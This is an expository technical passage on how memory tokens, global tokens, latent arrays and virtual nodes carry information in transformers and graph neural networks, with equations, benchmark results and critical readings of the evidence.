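The attention maps suggest that the model uses its memory tokens. In the first encoder layers, memory tokens attend to selected words, which would write information from those words into the tokens. In later layers, they attend mostly to each other or themselves. The decoder also attends to the memory tokens, especially in its middle layers. In one model with ten memory tokens, the tokens seemed to form three blocks, and an attention head usually treated all the tokens in a block alike.

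These maps show only attention weights, though, not how much the memory contributes. Burtsev and colleagues also changed the number of memory tokens in trained models without retraining.

| Memory tokens in training | None at test | 5 at test | 10 at test | 20 at test | 30 at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.75 | 18.22 | 25.07 | 12.39 | 7.87 |
| 20 | 3.87 | 9.75 | 14.51 | 25.58 | 7.51 |

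Removing the memory ruins the translations, so the trained models depend on it. But this doesn't prove that the memory holds information about the sentence. Language models also fail when they lose a first token whose vector is the same for every text. And adding ten tokens to the 10-token model, which deletes nothing, did almost as much damage as removing all ten. Much of the damage may come from disturbing the balance of attention the model learned. Swapping the memory vectors of two sentences would be a better test, because the translations should change if the vectors hold information about their sentences.

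The bottleneck model provides better evidence that memory tokens can store a sentence. Its memory tokens copy the words in the first two layers, and the decoder then attends almost entirely to the memory. The model still produces recognizable translations, so the memory must hold much of the sentence. But this network has to use the memory, so the result doesn't show how a network uses memory tokens when words can attend to each other.

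### Constants and working memory

A vector can help a network without storing anything about the current text. *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues, 2019) gave each attention head learned keys and values, called *persistent vectors*, that stay the same for every input.

The idea comes from the similarity between attention and the feed-forward block. A feed-forward block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. If that function is a softmax, the block computes

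$$y = \sum_n a_n u_n, \qquad a = \mathrm{softmax}(Vx),$$

where $u_n$ is a column of the second matrix and $V$ is the first matrix. This is attention with the rows of $V$ as keys and the vectors $u_n$ as values. Sukhbaatar and colleagues therefore removed the feed-forward block and added $N$ persistent pairs to the keys and values from the text:

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j + \sum_{n=1}^{N} P_{in} m_n, \qquad \sum_j A_{ij} + \sum_n P_{in} = 1 .$$

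Here $m_n$ is a persistent value and $P_{in}$ is its weight. With 1,024 persistent vectors per layer, a model with 39 million parameters predicted Wikipedia text at 1.01 bits per character, compared with 1.02 for a similar transformer of the same size with ordinary feed-forward blocks. A larger version with 114 million parameters matched an ordinary model with 209 million, at 0.98 bits. Persistent vectors can therefore replace a feed-forward block.

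The model did worse when it used separate softmaxes for attention to the persistent vectors and to the text. One possible reason is that a head can move weight away from the text only if both share a softmax. In a shared softmax, the persistent vectors could also serve as a sink. Gu and colleagues used the same method with a single pair, adding one learned key and value to each head.

Attention can select among persistent vectors, so what a head reads from them depends on the current token. But the model can't write to them as it processes a text. They can therefore hold something that is true of all texts, such as a fact about grammar, but not where a character is in a particular story. Tracking the character requires *working memory*, meaning vectors that change with the input.

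A memory token's function depends on the attention mask. In an encoder, it can gather information from the whole text. At the start of a left-to-right model's input, it is a stored constant, like BOS.

For example, *Hymba* (2024), a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that combines attention with state-space layers, puts learned meta tokens before every text. In the last layer, the attention that each meta token receives varies between articles, mathematics problems and code. The meta tokens come before the prompt, so they are constant and can't contain anything from it. The attention varies because different prompts produce different queries, which give more attention to different meta tokens. These attention patterns alone don't show how much the tokens improve predictions. In the much smaller models that Gu and colleagues trained, a learned token before every text hardly changed the loss.

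The Titans design (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) uses persistent tokens, which are learned vectors that don't depend on the input, and a separate module to store information about the text. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (Sapunov, 2026) groups that module with other external memories that change from one stretch of text to the next.

### Passing memory from one segment to the next

In a left-to-right model, memory tokens placed at the start of a text can't store information about it, because they can't attend to the words that follow. Memory tokens placed at the end can attend to the whole text, but none of the words before them can use what they store. *Recurrent Memory Transformer* (Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev, 2022) solved this by processing the text in segments and placing memory tokens at both the start and the end of each segment.

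The model puts the current memory vectors before the segment, where they are *read tokens*, and puts a second copy after it, where they are *write tokens*. The words can attend to the read tokens, and the write tokens can attend to everything in the segment. After the last layer, the model keeps the output vectors of the write tokens and uses them as the memory for the next segment. With $M_t$ for the memory and $X_t$ for the words of segment $t$,

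$$[R_t,\, H_t,\, W_t] = \mathrm{Transformer}([M_t,\, X_t,\, M_t]), \qquad M_{t+1} = W_t .$$

$R_t$, $H_t$ and $W_t$ are the outputs at the read tokens, the words and the write tokens, respectively. Only the memory passes from one segment to the next. The transformer needs no changes, so the method also works with already trained models.

Training the write tokens is a further problem. They come after the words in their own segment, so they can't help predict those words, and whether they stored the right information becomes clear only in later segments. *Backpropagation through time* handles this by passing gradients back through the memory to the segments that wrote it. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, a model with 10 memory tokens and 50-token segments had a perplexity of 30.7 when gradients stopped at the segment boundary. Passing them back through one segment lowered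 it to 28.0, and passing them through four lowered it to 26.3. But training through more segments takes more computation, and it became unstable with larger memories.

Using 150-token segments, Bulatov and colleagues compared recurrent memory with plain memory tokens and with Transformer-XL, whose cache keeps vectors from every layer.

| Model | Memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 29.95 |
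| Plain memory tokens | 10 tokens | 29.63 |
| Plain memory tokens | 150 tokens | 29.82 |
| Recurrent memory | 10 tokens | 25.04 |
| Recurrent memory | 25 tokens | 24.85 |
| Transformer-XL | Last 75 positions | 24.68 |
| Transformer-XL | Last 150 positions | 24.12 |

Plain memory tokens hardly help, even when there are as many of them as words. With recurrence, ten memory tokens lower perplexity by almost five points, so the benefit comes from carrying information over from earlier segments rather than from extra positions. Transformer-XL carries information over without memory tokens and does slightly better than the ten recurrent tokens, but it caches 75 positions in each of 16 layers, or 1,200 vectors.

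Memory tokens had a clearer advantage on artificial tasks. When the task was to copy a sequence split into nine segments, a model with recurrent memory did it perfectly, while Transformer-XL did about as badly as a model without memory. On quadratic equations split into six segments, the model with recurrent memory got 99% right and Transformer-XL got 93%. An ordinary transformer that received each equation whole also got 99%, so memory tokens made up for splitting the text and were unnecessary when full attention was possible.

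### Records on very long texts

A recurrent model can process texts far longer than those it was trained on because its memory has a fixed size. *Scaling Transformer to 1M tokens and beyond with RMT* (Bulatov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2023) added 10 memory tokens to BERT and trained it on up to seven segments. The model could then recall a fact across 4,096 segments, or about 2 million tokens. Training had to start with one segment and add more gradually; a model trained directly on four segments never learned the task.

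A year later, *In Search of Needles in a 11M Haystack* (2024) extended the record to 11 million tokens with GPT-2. *BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) then reported 50 million tokens for a successor, the Associative Recurrent Memory Transformer.

These records measure how long a model can retain a few facts, not how much it can store. In BABILong's simplest task, each text contains only 2 to 10 short facts about where people are, hidden in passages from books. The model can ignore the rest, whether that is a thousand tokens or ten million. In a harder task with up to 320 facts, Mamba, a state-space model of similar size, did better than the recurrent memory models.

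The small recurrent models beat GPT-4 on these tasks, but Kuratov and colleagues had trained them on each task separately, while GPT-4 had no such training. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B on only 1,000 examples greatly improved their scores, though they still scored lower than the recurrent models.

Memory tokens helped less in the 2023 experiments on more natural text. Two memory tokens helped GPT-2 predict the beginning of each segment in scientific papers, but giving it the preceding text helped more. When a model had to remember relevant results for a mathematical proof, training on four or more segments didn't improve its predictions for longer sequences. The researchers suggest that the model had mostly learned to complete a statement cut off at a segment boundary. They describe full attention as an upper bound for recurrent memory, because it can use the exact past vectors instead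 of a compressed version.

Later models have largely handled long texts in other ways. Llama 3.1, for example, was trained on progressively longer texts, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and Kimi K3 relies mostly on linear attention. The multimillion-token results are now mainly of historical interest, since they show how long a small memory can retain a few facts as the model reads through a text.

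### Memory for a repeated layer

Memory tokens are the only link between segments, but with full attention they duplicate existing links. A *Universal Transformer* is an intermediate case. It applies the same block repeatedly instead of stacking different layers. All its tokens can attend to each other, but each position's vector must hold both its current answer and any intermediate results that later steps need.

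Sapunov tested memory tokens in such a model on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles with 17 to 24 given digits. The model had 3.2 million parameters and applied its block up to 18 times, with a learned rule for when each token could stop. Memory tokens kept their updated vectors from one step to the next. A puzzle counted as solved only if all 81 cells were correct.

| Memory tokens | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
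|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 55.8% | 5.4% |
| 8 | 56.6% | 57.7% | 57.9% |
| 16 | 57.7% | 56.5% | 56.6% |
| 32 | 57.4% | 57.4% | 54.4% |
| 64 | 56.7% | 54.9% | 4.5% |

The difference between zero and eight tokens is far larger than any effect of plain memory tokens in the translation models. But the results look more like training either succeeding or failing than like accuracy rising gradually with added storage. Some runs with four tokens succeed, some with 64 fail, and all successful runs reach about the same accuracy.

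The stopping rule is another possible explanation. With its usual starting values, tokens stopped after about two steps at the beginning of training, and 9 of 13 runs failed, including many with memory tokens. The results in the table come from a version that initially favours using all 18 steps. Runs without memory still ended up stopping after 7 to 8.5 steps on average, while those with 8 to 32 memory tokens used at least 15.5. Memory tokens may therefore help prevent early stopping during training. However, Sapunov reports that models without memory failed in every depth mode tested, which suggests that early stopping isn't the whole cause.

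The memory tokens don't look like strong sinks. With 16 memory tokens and 81 cells, an even spread would give the memory about 16% of a cell's attention. At the last step, the heads gave it between 1% and 34%. In some heads, memory tokens also attended to cells, as working memory would require. Resetting the memory vectors at every step would properly test whether they serve as working memory, because the model would keep the extra positions but lose anything stored in them.

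More memory can also replace some of the repeated steps. In single runs with a small penalty for each step, the average number of steps fell from 11.6 with 8 memory tokens to 8.3 with 64. This didn't save computation. Each step had more tokens to process, so the total number of token updates rose by about 16%.

Other recursive models solve these puzzles without such tokens. The Tiny Recursive Model, which Sapunov cites, keeps a proposed solution and a separate set of intermediate vectors for every position. After training on variations of 1,000 puzzles, it solved 87.4% of the test puzzles, while Sapunov's model, trained on a similar set, solved 6 to 8%. A repeated layer may need extra working space, but memory tokens aren't the only way to provide it.

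## How do global and latent tokens carry information when attention is restricted?

Memory tokens made the clearest difference when a text came in segments and nothing else could carry information from one segment to the next. Extra tokens are similarly useful within a single text when each token can attend only to its neighbours. Designers restrict attention this way because the computation needed for full attention grows with the square of the text's length. They then add a few positions that every token can attend to.

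*Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020) gives each token an attention window of 512 tokens, half on each side. With these windows alone, information can move at most 256 positions per layer, or 3,072 positions in a 12-layer model, so the first token in a 4,096-token text can't affect the last. Even over shorter distances, information has to pass through intermediate tokens, which also have to represent their own words. A *global token* attends to every position, and every position attends to it, so information can move between any two tokens in two layers.

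This shortcut adds little computation. With 4,096 tokens, the windows alone require 4,096 × 512, or about 2.1 million, query-key pairs per head. Making 64 tokens global adds 64 × 4,096 pairs with those tokens as queries and the same number with them as keys, for a total of about 2.6 million. Full attention requires 16.8 million. If the text doubles in length, the restricted version needs 5.2 million pairs and full attention needs 67.1 million.

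### Which tokens become global?

The Star-Transformer (2019) has the simplest relay. *ETC* (Ainslie, Ontañón et al., 2020) describes it as a model in which each token attends only to its immediate neighbours and to one added token that summarizes the whole text. Graph networks use a similar device, the virtual node.

Longformer makes some existing tokens global, depending on the task, rather than adding new ones. For classification, the global token is [CLS]. For questions about a document, every token of the question is global. In WikiHop, where the model reads several documents and picks an answer from a list, the candidate answers are global too. Global tokens can therefore be words whose content the model needs. Global attention also has its own query, key and value matrices, which start as copies of the ordinary ones.

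ETC instead puts its global tokens in a separate sequence, typically with one token per sentence. Learned labels mark which words belong to which sentence token. On some datasets, results improved when each sentence token could attend only to words in its own sentence. Words in different sentences are still only two steps apart, because every word can attend to every sentence token. Pre-training also includes a task for these tokens, in which the model infers the summary vectors of hidden sentences from the surrounding text. Longformer has no such training, so it must learn to use its global tokens during fine-tuning.

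*Big Bird* (Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) combines windowed attention and global tokens with attention to randomly chosen tokens. One version makes existing tokens global, and the other adds new global tokens, as ETC does. *GMAT* (Gupta and Berant, 2020) puts learned memory tokens before the text, as the Memory Transformer does, but lets the text tokens use any restricted attention pattern.

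All these relays work in encoders, which have no causal mask, so a global token at the start can attend to the text after it. Beltagy and colleagues' left-to-right models relied on attention windows, a few of which had gaps so that they reached further.

### What can one global token do in principle?

Zaheer and colleagues prove that a transformer with a single global token can approximate any continuous function from one sequence of $n$ vectors to another, for inputs in a bounded range. Their proof needs only a star-shaped pattern. If $N(i)$ is the set of positions that token $i$ can attend to, and token 0 is the global one, the pattern is

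$$N(0) = \{1, \dots, n\}, \qquad N(i) = \{0, i\} \quad \text{for } i \ge 1 .$$

Ordinary tokens don't even need to attend to their neighbours.

The proof first rounds the inputs to a grid with spacing $\delta$, which leaves a finite number of possible texts. The network then processes the tokens one at a time. Token $i$ attends to the global token and shifts its own vector by an amount that depends on the global token's vector. The global token then attends to token $i$ and shifts its own vector, which then encodes the first $i$ tokens. After $n$ rounds, the global token's vector is a unique code for the whole text. One more layer gives every token a code that identifies both the text and the token's place in it, and feed-forward layers map each code to the right output.

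No practical network could work like this. With $n$ tokens of $d$ numbers each and a grid spacing of $\delta$, every round multiplies the global token's code by about $\delta^{-(n+1)d}$. For ten tokens with one number each and a grid spacing of 0.1, the code grows to about $10^{120}$, and it must be accurate to within one grid step for the proof to work. The lookup takes on the order of $n\,\delta^{-nd}$ feed-forward layers, which is 100 billion in this example. The theorem therefore shows that restricted attention with a global token doesn't rule out any continuous function, but it doesn't show how efficiently a network could compute one.

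Zaheer and colleagues also prove that sparse attention is Turing complete, meaning it can simulate any computer program if its numbers have unlimited precision. Their proof uses local and random links and doesn't need a global token.

Sparse attention can need far more layers than full attention to do the same task. An example is finding, for each of $n$ unit vectors, the vector furthest from it. One layer of full attention can do this by using $-u_i$ as the query and $u_j$ as the key, so that the most distant vector gets the highest score and the head copies it. A sparse network whose number of attention links is roughly proportional to $n$ needs close to $n$ layers.

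This bound depends on the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which states that no algorithm can determine whether any two of $n$ binary vectors are perpendicular in much less than $n^2$ time. A solution to the furthest-vector task would answer that question with little extra computation. Since $l$ sparse layers take time roughly proportional to $n \times l$, a network that solved the task with far fewer than $n$ layers would contradict the conjecture. The bound still applies when the network has global tokens, because the argument covers every attention pattern with so few links.

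The bound matters less at moderate sequence lengths. With 4,096 tokens, seven layers of the pattern in the cost example make more comparisons than one layer of full attention. Counting comparisons therefore doesn't rule out a 12-layer solution, though it doesn't show that one exists.

### How much do global tokens contribute?

BigBird's published comparisons don't isolate the effect of global tokens. On SQuAD, a test with questions about short passages, a version with windows and random links scored 85.1, compared with 88.5 for BERT-base. That comparison has no version that also includes global tokens. Zaheer and colleagues compared adding new global tokens with making existing tokens global. Added tokens did better at finding the relevant passage in Natural Questions (73.9 vs. 70.8) and slightly worse on TriviaQA (78.7 vs. 79.5). However, the version with added tokens also had 230 to 430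 global tokens instead of 128, and no random links.

Longformer's results on WikiHop are more informative. The model scored 73.8% with global attention, 72.2% when global and local attention shared the same matrices, and 65.5% without global attention. The difference between the last two scores, 6.7 points, comes from the global links themselves. Ainslie and colleagues give a median input length of 1,541 tokens, so a chain of windows can connect the ends of most inputs. The drop suggests that such a chain carries information poorly even over distances it can cover. RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, read the documents in separate pieces and still scored 72.4%, probably because each piece came with its own copy of the question.

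Gupta and Berant ran the cleanest tests. In some experiments, they split the text into chunks and let each token attend only to its own chunk and the memory tokens, so any information moving between chunks had to pass through the memory tokens. They also used an attention pattern that groups tokens with similar vectors. In the majority tasks, numbers are paired, and the model labels each number in a list with whichever member of its pair is more common. It succeeds only if every label is right.

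| Task | Ordinary attention | Memory tokens | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 8,192 numbers, one pair | Groups of similar tokens | 8 | 15% | 98% |
| Majority, 512 numbers, three pairs | Groups of similar tokens | 8 | 86% | 98% |
| SQuAD (F1) | Chunks of 8 | 64 | 14.6 | 84.2 |
| SQuAD (F1) | Chunks of 512 | 64 | 88.5 | 89.2 |
| Hidden words, Wikipedia (error) | Chunks of 8 | 64 | 53.1% | 33.0% |
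| Hidden words, Wikipedia (error) | Chunks of 512 | 64 | 29.2% | 29.2% |

With chunks of eight tokens, the memory recovered most of the performance lost by restricting attention. With chunks of 512, it made no difference on Wikipedia, where a word's neighbours usually provide enough context, but on books it lowered perplexity slightly, from 4.40 to 4.35. The small gain on SQuAD with chunks of 512 can't have come from linking chunks, because each input was at most 384 tokens long and fitted into one.

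Relaying information through memory tokens can also reduce accuracy. On arithmetic questions about a short story, splitting the text into two chunks lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 62.2%, and adding 30 memory tokens lowered it to 51.4%. When Gupta and Berant gave the memory tokens their own attention matrices, accuracy rose to 86.7%. Their model already used the same weights for its encoder and decoder, which may have left too little flexibility to handle memory tokens as well. Longformer also benefited from separate matrices, but much less.

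### Reading a long input through a few latents

In the designs so far, tokens can usually still attend to some of their neighbours. The *Set Transformer* (2018) removes these links as well. It processes sets, such as points on a plane, whose elements have no order and so no obvious neighbours. Each block has $m$ learned vectors called *inducing points*, which read the whole set and then pass the result back to its elements:

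$$H = \mathrm{Attn}(I;\, X), \qquad X' = \mathrm{Attn}(X;\, H) .$$

As before, the first argument supplies the queries. $I$ contains the $m$ inducing points and $X$ the $n$ elements, so a block needs $2mn$ query-key pairs instead of $n^2$. For 4,096 elements and 64 inducing points, that is about 0.5 million instead of 16.8 million. *Set Transformer* gives the example of clustering points in a plane, where the inducing points could spread out like a grid and two elements could compare their positions through nearby grid points.

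The Memory Transformer's bottleneck variant has almost the same structure as the Set Transformer, but it carries its memory vectors from layer to layer, while each Set Transformer block starts with its own learned inducing points. *Efficient Transformers* (2020), a survey, therefore describes inducing points as a static form of memory. The elements keep their own vectors throughout, so only information about other elements has to pass through the inducing points. The design is still used, for example in *From Mice to Trains* (2026) for statistical inference on graphs.

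The *Perceiver* (2021) goes further and does not update the input at all. A small array of $N$ latent tokens attends to $M$ inputs, and a deep transformer then processes only the latents. Reading the input involves $MN$ attention pairs and each latent layer involves $N^2$, so the computation added by each latent layer does not depend on the input's length. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 50,176 inputs. With 512 latents, reading it takes about 25.7 million pairs and each latent layer takes 0.26 million, while one layer of full attention over the pixels would take 2.5 billion.

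Everything the Perceiver uses must therefore fit into its latents. A severe bottleneck may prevent the network from capturing all the necessary detail, so the latents read the input several times, and information from earlier reads can guide later ones. The model reached 78.0% accuracy on ImageNet, which shows that such a bottleneck can leave enough information to classify an image. A task that needs an answer for every pixel is a harder test than classification, which needs only one answer per image.

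### Registers that connect images

*VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides such a test. The model takes several images of a scene and predicts the depth of every pixel and the position of each camera. Each image has 16 registers. The model alternates between attention within each image and attention across all images, which requires more computation. In a quarter of the cross-image layers, only the registers attend to each other. Patches pass information to their own image's registers in one layer, the registers exchange it with those of other images, and patches in those images receive it in a later layer.

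A 512 by 512 pixel image has 1,024 patch tokens, 16 registers and one camera token. For 24 images, full attention across all tokens involves about 624 million query-key pairs, while attention among only the registers involves about 147,000.

| Layers connecting images | Result |
|---|---|
| All use full attention | Average error in 3D position of 0.071 |
| A quarter use only registers | Error of 0.073, with about 23% less computation in training |
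| All use only registers | Accuracy falls to about that of the earlier VGGT model, with 6% of the computation |

Replacing a quarter of the layers barely reduces accuracy, perhaps because the remaining layers still let patches attend directly to patches in other images. Without those layers, processing 1,000 images takes 11.7 seconds instead of 240.2, but the model is less accurate. The registers can carry enough information for a useful reconstruction, but not everything that direct attention provides.

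The largest VGGT-Ω model also set records. On Sintel, a set of animated scenes with moving objects, it scored 40.0 for estimating camera positions within a strict error limit, compared with 22.5 for the best earlier method. This result doesn't show how much the registers contribute, because the model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 times as much labelled data as its predecessor.

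Wang and colleagues also tested whether the registers are useful outside the model. They froze VGGT-Ω and gave its registers to a robot control model as extra input, which raised the average success rate on simulated tasks from 97.1% to 98.5%. In another test, a small network that could read only the registers learned to match videos with written descriptions. It picked the right description out of 100 for 76.8% of the videos. But Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all of VGGT-Ω for this test, so the registers may have gained some of the information during fine-tuning. The robot test avoids this problem, but it doesn't compare the registers with extra tokens from another image model.

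### How wide does a relay have to be?

The number of global tokens limits what a relay can deliver in one layer. If an ordinary token gives weight $A_{is}$ to each of $g$ global tokens, a head adds

$$\sum_{s=1}^{g} A_{is}\, v_s$$

to what the token reads locally. With a single global token, every reader gets the same vector, only scaled up or down. With several, each reader can choose its own mixture of $g$ vectors. This is enough for the majority task, where all 8,192 tokens need the same piece of information and eight memory tokens work almost perfectly. It suits the furthest-vector task poorly, because each token may need a different answer.

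Predicting hidden words falls between these cases. Gupta and Berant discarded the text's own vectors after nine layers and kept only 64 memory vectors, from which the last three layers had to reconstruct all 512 positions. The error on hidden words rose from 29.2% to 33.0%. On SQuAD, the model scored 87.1, against 88.6 for BERT. Compressing after three layers instead of nine lowered the SQuAD score to 84.6, so the number of memory vectors alone doesn't determine the result.

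A single vector has more than enough raw storage for a text of 512 tokens. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so each token takes about 15 bits and the whole text about 7,700, while a vector of 768 16-bit numbers has 12,288 bits. BigBird's proof relies on a dense code of this kind, but attention computes weighted averages, and training may never find a way to pack and unpack the code.

A global token gathers information at least one layer before another token reads it, so what it gathers can't depend on that token's current query. Full attention avoids this delay by comparing each query directly with every key. Longformer partly solves the problem by making the question tokens global, so they can gather information relevant to the question. Similarly, Gupta and Berant got better results on HotpotQA, where a model has to combine facts from different paragraphs, when they replaced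 the learned memory tokens with the first 64 tokens of the question.

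## What do virtual nodes in graph networks show about adding a shared token?

Longformer and similar models restrict attention to save computation. In a graph neural network, the restriction comes from the data. In a graph of a molecule, for example, the nodes are atoms, the edges are chemical bonds, and each atom exchanges information only with the atoms bonded to it. Graphs are therefore useful for measuring how much a shared token helps information travel between distant parts of an input.

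Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that many graph networks follow one scheme, which they called message passing. Each node $i$ has a vector $h_i$. At every step it adds up messages from its neighbours $N(i)$ and then updates its vector:

$$m_i^{(t+1)} = \sum_{j \in N(i)} M\big(h_i^{(t)}, h_j^{(t)}, e_{ij}\big), \qquad h_i^{(t+1)} = U\big(h_i^{(t)}, m_i^{(t+1)}\big) .$$

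$M$ and $U$ are learned functions, and $e_{ij}$ contains features of the edge, such as the type of bond. After the last step, a readout function combines the node vectors into a prediction for the whole graph.

### A node connected to all the others

A *virtual node* is an extra node joined to every node of the graph. If $g$ is its vector and $n$ is the number of ordinary nodes, a common version is

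$$g^{(t+1)} = U_g\Big(g^{(t)},\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j^{(t)}\Big), \qquad h_i^{(t+1)} = U\big(h_i^{(t)}, m_i^{(t+1)}, g^{(t)}\big) .$$

In a line of ten nodes, information from node 1 normally takes nine steps to reach node 10. With a virtual node $g$, it takes two, one to enter $g$ and one to leave it. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) explains that one step isn't enough because node 10 reads the vector that $g$ had before its update. Attention between all pairs of nodes takes only one step.

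Gilmer and colleagues described their version, the master node, as a "global scratch space" that every node reads from and writes to. It had its own update weights, and its vector could be longer than those of the atoms. They tested it on QM9, which has about 130,000 small organic molecules and 13 properties to predict. Their score is the average error divided by the error that chemists consider acceptable, so lower is better. Without the atoms' spatial positions, the basic network scored 3.47, and adding the master node lowered this to 2.62.

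Shorter paths probably don't fully explain why the master node helped. Linking every unconnected pair of atoms, which leaves all atoms one step apart, lowered the score only to 2.90. Keeping the original graph and using a better readout at the end lowered it to 2.57. QM9 molecules also have at most nine atoms other than hydrogen, so messages don't have far to travel. The master node may have helped mainly by giving the network more capacity or a better summary of the molecule.

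### Too many messages for one vector

In larger graphs, messages from distant nodes can arrive but have little effect. In a tree where every node has two children, 512 nodes lie nine steps below the root, and all the information that reaches the root from them has to fit into one fixed-size vector. This compression is called *over-squashing*. It can also happen over short distances. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) gives the example of two dense clusters joined by a few edges, which have to carry all the information that passes between the clusters.

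Researchers measure over-squashing by how much a small change at one node can affect another. For two nodes $i$ and $s$ that are $r$ steps apart, Lee gives the bound

$$\left\lvert \frac{\partial h_i^{(r)}}{\partial h_s^{(0)}} \right\rvert \le c^{\,r}\, (A^r)_{is},$$

where $A$ contains the weights of the edges and $c$ limits how much one step can amplify a change. If each node in the ten-node line averages its neighbours, $(A^9)_{is}$ for the two ends is 1/256, because the signal halves at each of the eight nodes between them. Through the virtual node, the weight is 1/10 after two steps. That is a large improvement, but in a graph of 1,000 nodes the weight would be only 1/1,000. The virtual node shortens the path by squeezing the whole graph into one vector.

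Southern, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Virtual Nodes*, worked out how much a virtual node can help. They use the *commute time* between two nodes, the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from one to the other and back. They build on an earlier theorem: if a prediction depends strongly enough on the combination of two nodes' features, a network with bounded weights needs at least one eighth as many layers as the commute time between them. For the ends of the ten-node line, the commute time is 162, so such a prediction needs at least 21 layers. Adding a virtual node reduces the commute time to about 47 and the minimum to 6 layers.

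Southern and colleagues also derive the average change in commute time over all pairs of nodes. If $a$ is the number of edges divided by the number of nodes, which is half the average number of neighbours, their result simplifies to

$$4 \sum_{k} \frac{\lambda_k - a}{\lambda_k^2 + \lambda_k} .$$

The $\lambda_k$ are the $n-1$ nonzero eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records which nodes are connected. A term is negative, and so reduces the commute time, when its eigenvalue is below $a$. Graphs with narrow bottlenecks have small eigenvalues, so they benefit most. In a graph where every node is already connected to every other, these eigenvalues all equal $n$ and every term is positive, so the virtual node makes communication slightly slower by this measure. With ten nodes, the commute time rises from 18 to 20.

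When Southern and colleagues computed the change for 100 graphs of peptides, small molecules and images, it was usually negative.

### The same message for every node

Suppose node 1 in the ten-node line holds the number 10 and all the others hold 0. The virtual node averages these to 1 and sends the 1 to node 10. If node 5 holds the 10 instead, node 10 still receives a 1, so the average doesn't show which node held the 10. Southern and colleagues prove more generally that when a virtual node takes a plain average, all nodes more than two edges away from a given node affect it in exactly the same way over two steps. Attention can give each of those distant nodes a different weight.

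Their modified version changes the order of the updates. The nodes first exchange messages with their neighbours, the virtual node then averages the results, and every node reads that average within the same layer. A node's local messages can now raise or lower its contribution to the average, with about the same amount of computation as before. All nodes still receive the same vector, so the weights depend on the sender but not on the receiver.

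The table shows results for one type of message-passing network and, for comparison, GPS, which combines message passing with full attention. Higher is better except for the peptide structure error.

| Task | No virtual node | Ordinary virtual node | Modified virtual node | GPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, images as graphs | 69.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 72.3 |
| MNIST, images as graphs | – | 98.1 | 98.6 | 98.1 |
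| Peptide function | 67.7 | 67.1 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Peptide structure (error) | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.246 | 0.251 |
| Molecules active against HIV | – | 76.9 | 79.1 | 78.8 |

The modified virtual node did better than the ordinary one on all eight tasks that Southern and colleagues tried, but the gain was large only on CIFAR10. The ordinary virtual node barely helped on CIFAR10 and didn't help on either peptide task, so shorter paths alone made little difference on these tasks.

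Southern and colleagues attribute the CIFAR10 gain to the unequal weights. To check whether tasks need unequal weights, they replaced every row of GPS's attention matrix with the average row, so that all nodes receive the same mixture. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 71.5% on CIFAR10 and hardly changed on the other three tasks they tested. But an average row can still favour some senders over others, so this mainly tests whether receivers need different mixtures, and the modified virtual node doesn't provide those either. Its gain of almost six points may also come partly from the new order of updates, which delivers global information one layer sooner.

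### Can a virtual node imitate attention?

Nodes that receive the same shared vector can still compute different things, because each node can combine it with its own vector. Cai, Hy and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection Between MPNN and Graph Transformer*, use this to show that message passing with a virtual node can approximate a self-attention layer as closely as desired. The size of the network needed depends on the kind of attention. Here $d$ is the number of features per node.

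| Attention to approximate | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Constant | Constant |
| Softmax | Constant | Grows as $n^d$ |
| Softmax, for restricted inputs | Grows as $n$ | Constant |

Linear attention replaces $\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)$ with a product $\phi(q_i)^\top \phi(k_j)$, where $\phi$ turns a vector into $m$ positive numbers. The output for node $i$ is then

$$o_i = \frac{\phi(q_i)^\top \sum_j \phi(k_j)\, v_j^\top}{\phi(q_i)^\top \sum_j \phi(k_j)} .$$

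Neither sum depends on $i$, so the virtual node can compute both once and send them to every node, which combines them with its own query. Together the sums contain $(d+1)m$ numbers, or 4,160 if $d$ and $m$ are both 64, regardless of the graph's size. The virtual node's vector has to be much longer than an ordinary node's, and the small networks that compute $\phi$ may need a width that grows exponentially with $d$.

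In an experiment on forecasting sea surface temperature, with 900 nodes per graph, adding a virtual node to a message-passing network lowered its error by 4% to 7%. With the virtual node, the network also outperformed a linear transformer by 0.4% to 4%.

The exponential in softmax attention can't be split into a finite number of such features. For a constant number of layers, Cai and colleagues instead rely on a general theorem about networks that process sets. With three features per node, the theorem guarantees that a width of about 290 is enough for 10 nodes, and about 177,000 for 100. They note that this takes more computation than direct attention when $d$ is above 2.

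The remaining construction keeps the width constant and handles the nodes one at a time. Each ordinary node stores its original features and two running totals, for the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula. In the first layer, the virtual node uses attention to select node 1 and copies its features. In the next layer, every node $i$ reads this copy, adds $\exp(q_i \cdot k_1)$ to its denominator and adds $\exp(q_i \cdot k_1)\,v_1$ to its numerator, while the virtual node selects node 2. Once every node has processed all $n$ copies, it divides its numerator by its denominator to get the attention output. This takes $n + 2$ layers, or 12 for the ten-node line.

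The virtual node holds only one node's features at a time, so it doesn't need the enormous code that the global token needs in BigBird's proof.

The drawback is that the virtual node must be able to give any chosen node the highest score. This is possible only if no node's features lie inside the region spanned by the others. If three nodes have the single features 1, 2 and 3, a linear score can rank the 1 or the 3 highest, but never the 2. Cai and colleagues relax this condition with a more flexible kind of attention, but still call the remaining assumption strong.

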